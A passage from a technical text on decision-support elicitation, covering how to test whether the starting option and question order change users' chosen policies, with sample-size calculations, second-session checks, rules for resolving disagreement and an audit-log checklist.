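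These figures show that the techniques work against the two biases built into the simulation. In *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksen vähentämisestä Even Swaps –menetelmässä*, a related simulation study in Finnish, Jenytin (2016) warns against fitting techniques too closely to known biases, since real users may have others. Jenytin also notes that users who can't pick their own measuring stick may be less sure of their answers, and that the techniques still needed testing in practice. A longer procedure could also tire users, offsetting some of the gain.

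### Many users: random starts and orders

A designer with many users can extend the random-start test described earlier by also assigning question orders at random, and then compare the policies that the groups choose. This test varies only the route, whereas Buchanan and Corner compared two different methods.

In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1991, and that Morton and Fasolo retell, people chose between job X, with little social contact and a 20-minute commute, and job Y, with more contact and a 60-minute commute. Some imagined that they currently had an isolated job 10 minutes away, while others imagined that they had a very sociable one 80 minutes away. In the first group, 70% chose X, compared with 33% in the second.

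The number of users needed depends on the size of the difference. To detect shares p₁ and p₂ with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about:

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p is the average of the two shares.

| Share choosing A from each start | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 33% | 27 |
| 70% and 50% | 93 |
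| 60% and 50% | 387 |
| 53% and 50% | about 4,400 |

The effect in the last row is roughly the size of the loop in the previous section's model, where two starting points led to different policies for about 3% of users. Few companies would detect an effect that small with this test. Even with 93 users in each group, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true difference of up to about 14 percentage points in either direction.

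The difference between the groups is also a lower bound on the share of people the route affects. If 70% choose A from one start and 50% from the other, at least 20% of users would have ended up with a different policy had they taken the other route. The true share may be higher, because some users may move towards A while others move away from it.

A designer can test two starts and two orders together by assigning users to the four combinations. About 47 users per group then give each comparison the same precision as two groups of 93, provided the effect of the start doesn't depend on the order. The analysis should include every user who reached a result and compare how many gave up on each route. If one start drives away the users who dislike it, satisfaction among those who remain will be higher than it would have been among everyone who began there.

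### One user: a second session

A single user can't be assigned to two groups, but can go through a second session after a delay. The second session should start from a different option, ask the questions in a different order, and list the objectives differently on the screen. It should not show the first result.

Remembered answers make the routes look more alike than they are. Suppose the user errs on 10% of answers, so 18% of repeated answers should reverse. If the user copies half of the answers from memory, only 9% reverse, and the formula from the earlier section gives an error rate of about 5%. The system then gives too much weight to the answers from both sessions. The user may also remember the winning policy and steer towards it, in which case the agreement only shows that they remembered it.

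A longer delay makes the user less likely to remember earlier answers but leaves more time for preferences to change. Testing the same trade-offs with different options, such as D against E instead of A against B, is often better because the user has no earlier answer to copy. If the two sessions end at different policies, a few exact repeats can help identify the cause. If the user answers the repeats the same way, the route is the likely cause. If those answers reverse, the user may have changed their mind or may answer noisily.

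Choices made in the first session may also influence answers in the second. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) investigated whether choice blindness carries over to later choices. If it does, a user's answers in the second session could be consistent with a choice they never made. However, *Does choice change preferences*, a large preregistered experiment with money lotteries, randomized people's first choices and found no support for the idea that choosing an option makes people like it more. Policies are less familiar than money, so the effect could still occur with them.

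Repetition alone can also change answers. Duffy and Loch-Temzelides, in *A double-slit experiment with human subjects*, measured the same attribute repeatedly in a large pool of people and found that an identical second measurement could differ significantly from the first. A designer should therefore have some pilot users repeat the same route. If 25% of them finish at a different policy the second time, compared with 30% of users who take a new route, the change of route accounts for little of the disagreement.

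Two sessions with the same software use the same list of objectives and the same utility function. For important problems, Lahtinen (2017) suggests running two independent problem-solving processes in parallel. For example, two analysts advising the operators of a reservoir could each choose the objectives, options and questions without seeing the other's work. This takes much more effort, but it also tests decisions that changing the question order would not, such as the choice of objectives.

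### When the routes disagree

Suppose the first route gives a weight on speed of 0.60 and the second gives 0.30, and exact repeats show no sign that the user changed their mind in between. The table shows how many points of utility each policy would lose compared with the best policy at each weight.

| Policy | Loss at 0.60 | Loss at 0.30 | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (9, 3) | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
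| D = (8, 4) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| B = (6, 6) | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.55 |
| E = (5, 7) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0.45** |
| C = (3, 8) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |

B has the smallest worst-case loss, although it is not the best policy at either weight. If the designer considers the two records equally credible, E has a slightly lower average loss than B. The worst-case rule is better when nobody can say which route to trust, and the average is better when there is evidence for the probabilities. Both rules are much safer than acting on the first session alone, which would risk a loss of 1.7.

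The usual alternative is to vary the weights and see when the ranking changes. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes a workshop in which experts ranked categories of dry food by their impact on health and trade. They varied the weights and uncertain scores until they were satisfied that the ranking was robust. This shows how far the weights can move before the result changes, but not how far another route would move them. In the example, A stays best at every weight above 0.50, so a designer who tried 0.55 and 0.65 would call the result robust.

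The system can also return the choice to the user, which is preferable when the user is available and even the best compromise loses a noticeable amount. If this user notices differences of half a point, as in the earlier threshold model, B's worst-case loss of 0.6 is enough to justify asking. The system should show A, B, E and C together in random order and explain that two sessions led to different results. It should not say which policy came first, because the user may defend that one to stay consistent. It should accept "about equally good" as an answer, as with prompts about contradictions. Lahtinen notes that different results are not necessarily a concern, since a problem can have more than one satisfactory solution.

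The user makes the final choice on a screen too, so the layout could also influence it. But the user now sees the trade-off that the two routes disagreed about and decides it directly, rather than having it depend on which session the system happened to run.

### What to log

Other people can audit a result only if they can reconstruct the route. *Improving the practice of model based problem solving* (2018), Lahtinen's dissertation, includes a checklist to help teams reflect on their path and what drove it. For an elicitation session, the log should contain at least the following:

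| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The objectives, the options and their scores, and who chose them | Look for missing objectives or options |
| The starting option and question order, and how the system assigned them | Test whether the route influenced the result |
| Each screen as the user saw it, with its wording, layout and current option | Look for order and reference effects |
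| The rule that selected each question, and the software version | Reproduce the sequence of questions |
| Every answer with its time, including practice answers and answers the user later revised | Recompute the posterior |
| Prompts about contradictions, and any answers the system discounted or discarded | Separate what the user said unprompted from what followed a prompt |
| The response model, its settings and the starting probabilities | Repeat the calculation with other assumptions |
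| The delay before the second route, and its full record even if it disagreed | Check the comparison between routes |
| The losses of each candidate policy, the final choice, and who made it | Judge whether the decision followed from the evidence |
| In a group test, how many users started, finished and were excluded on each route | Check that the groups are still comparable |

Before the first session, the designer should write down the planned comparison, the number of users and the rule for handling disagreement. Otherwise, the designer could try several routes and report only the two that agree.
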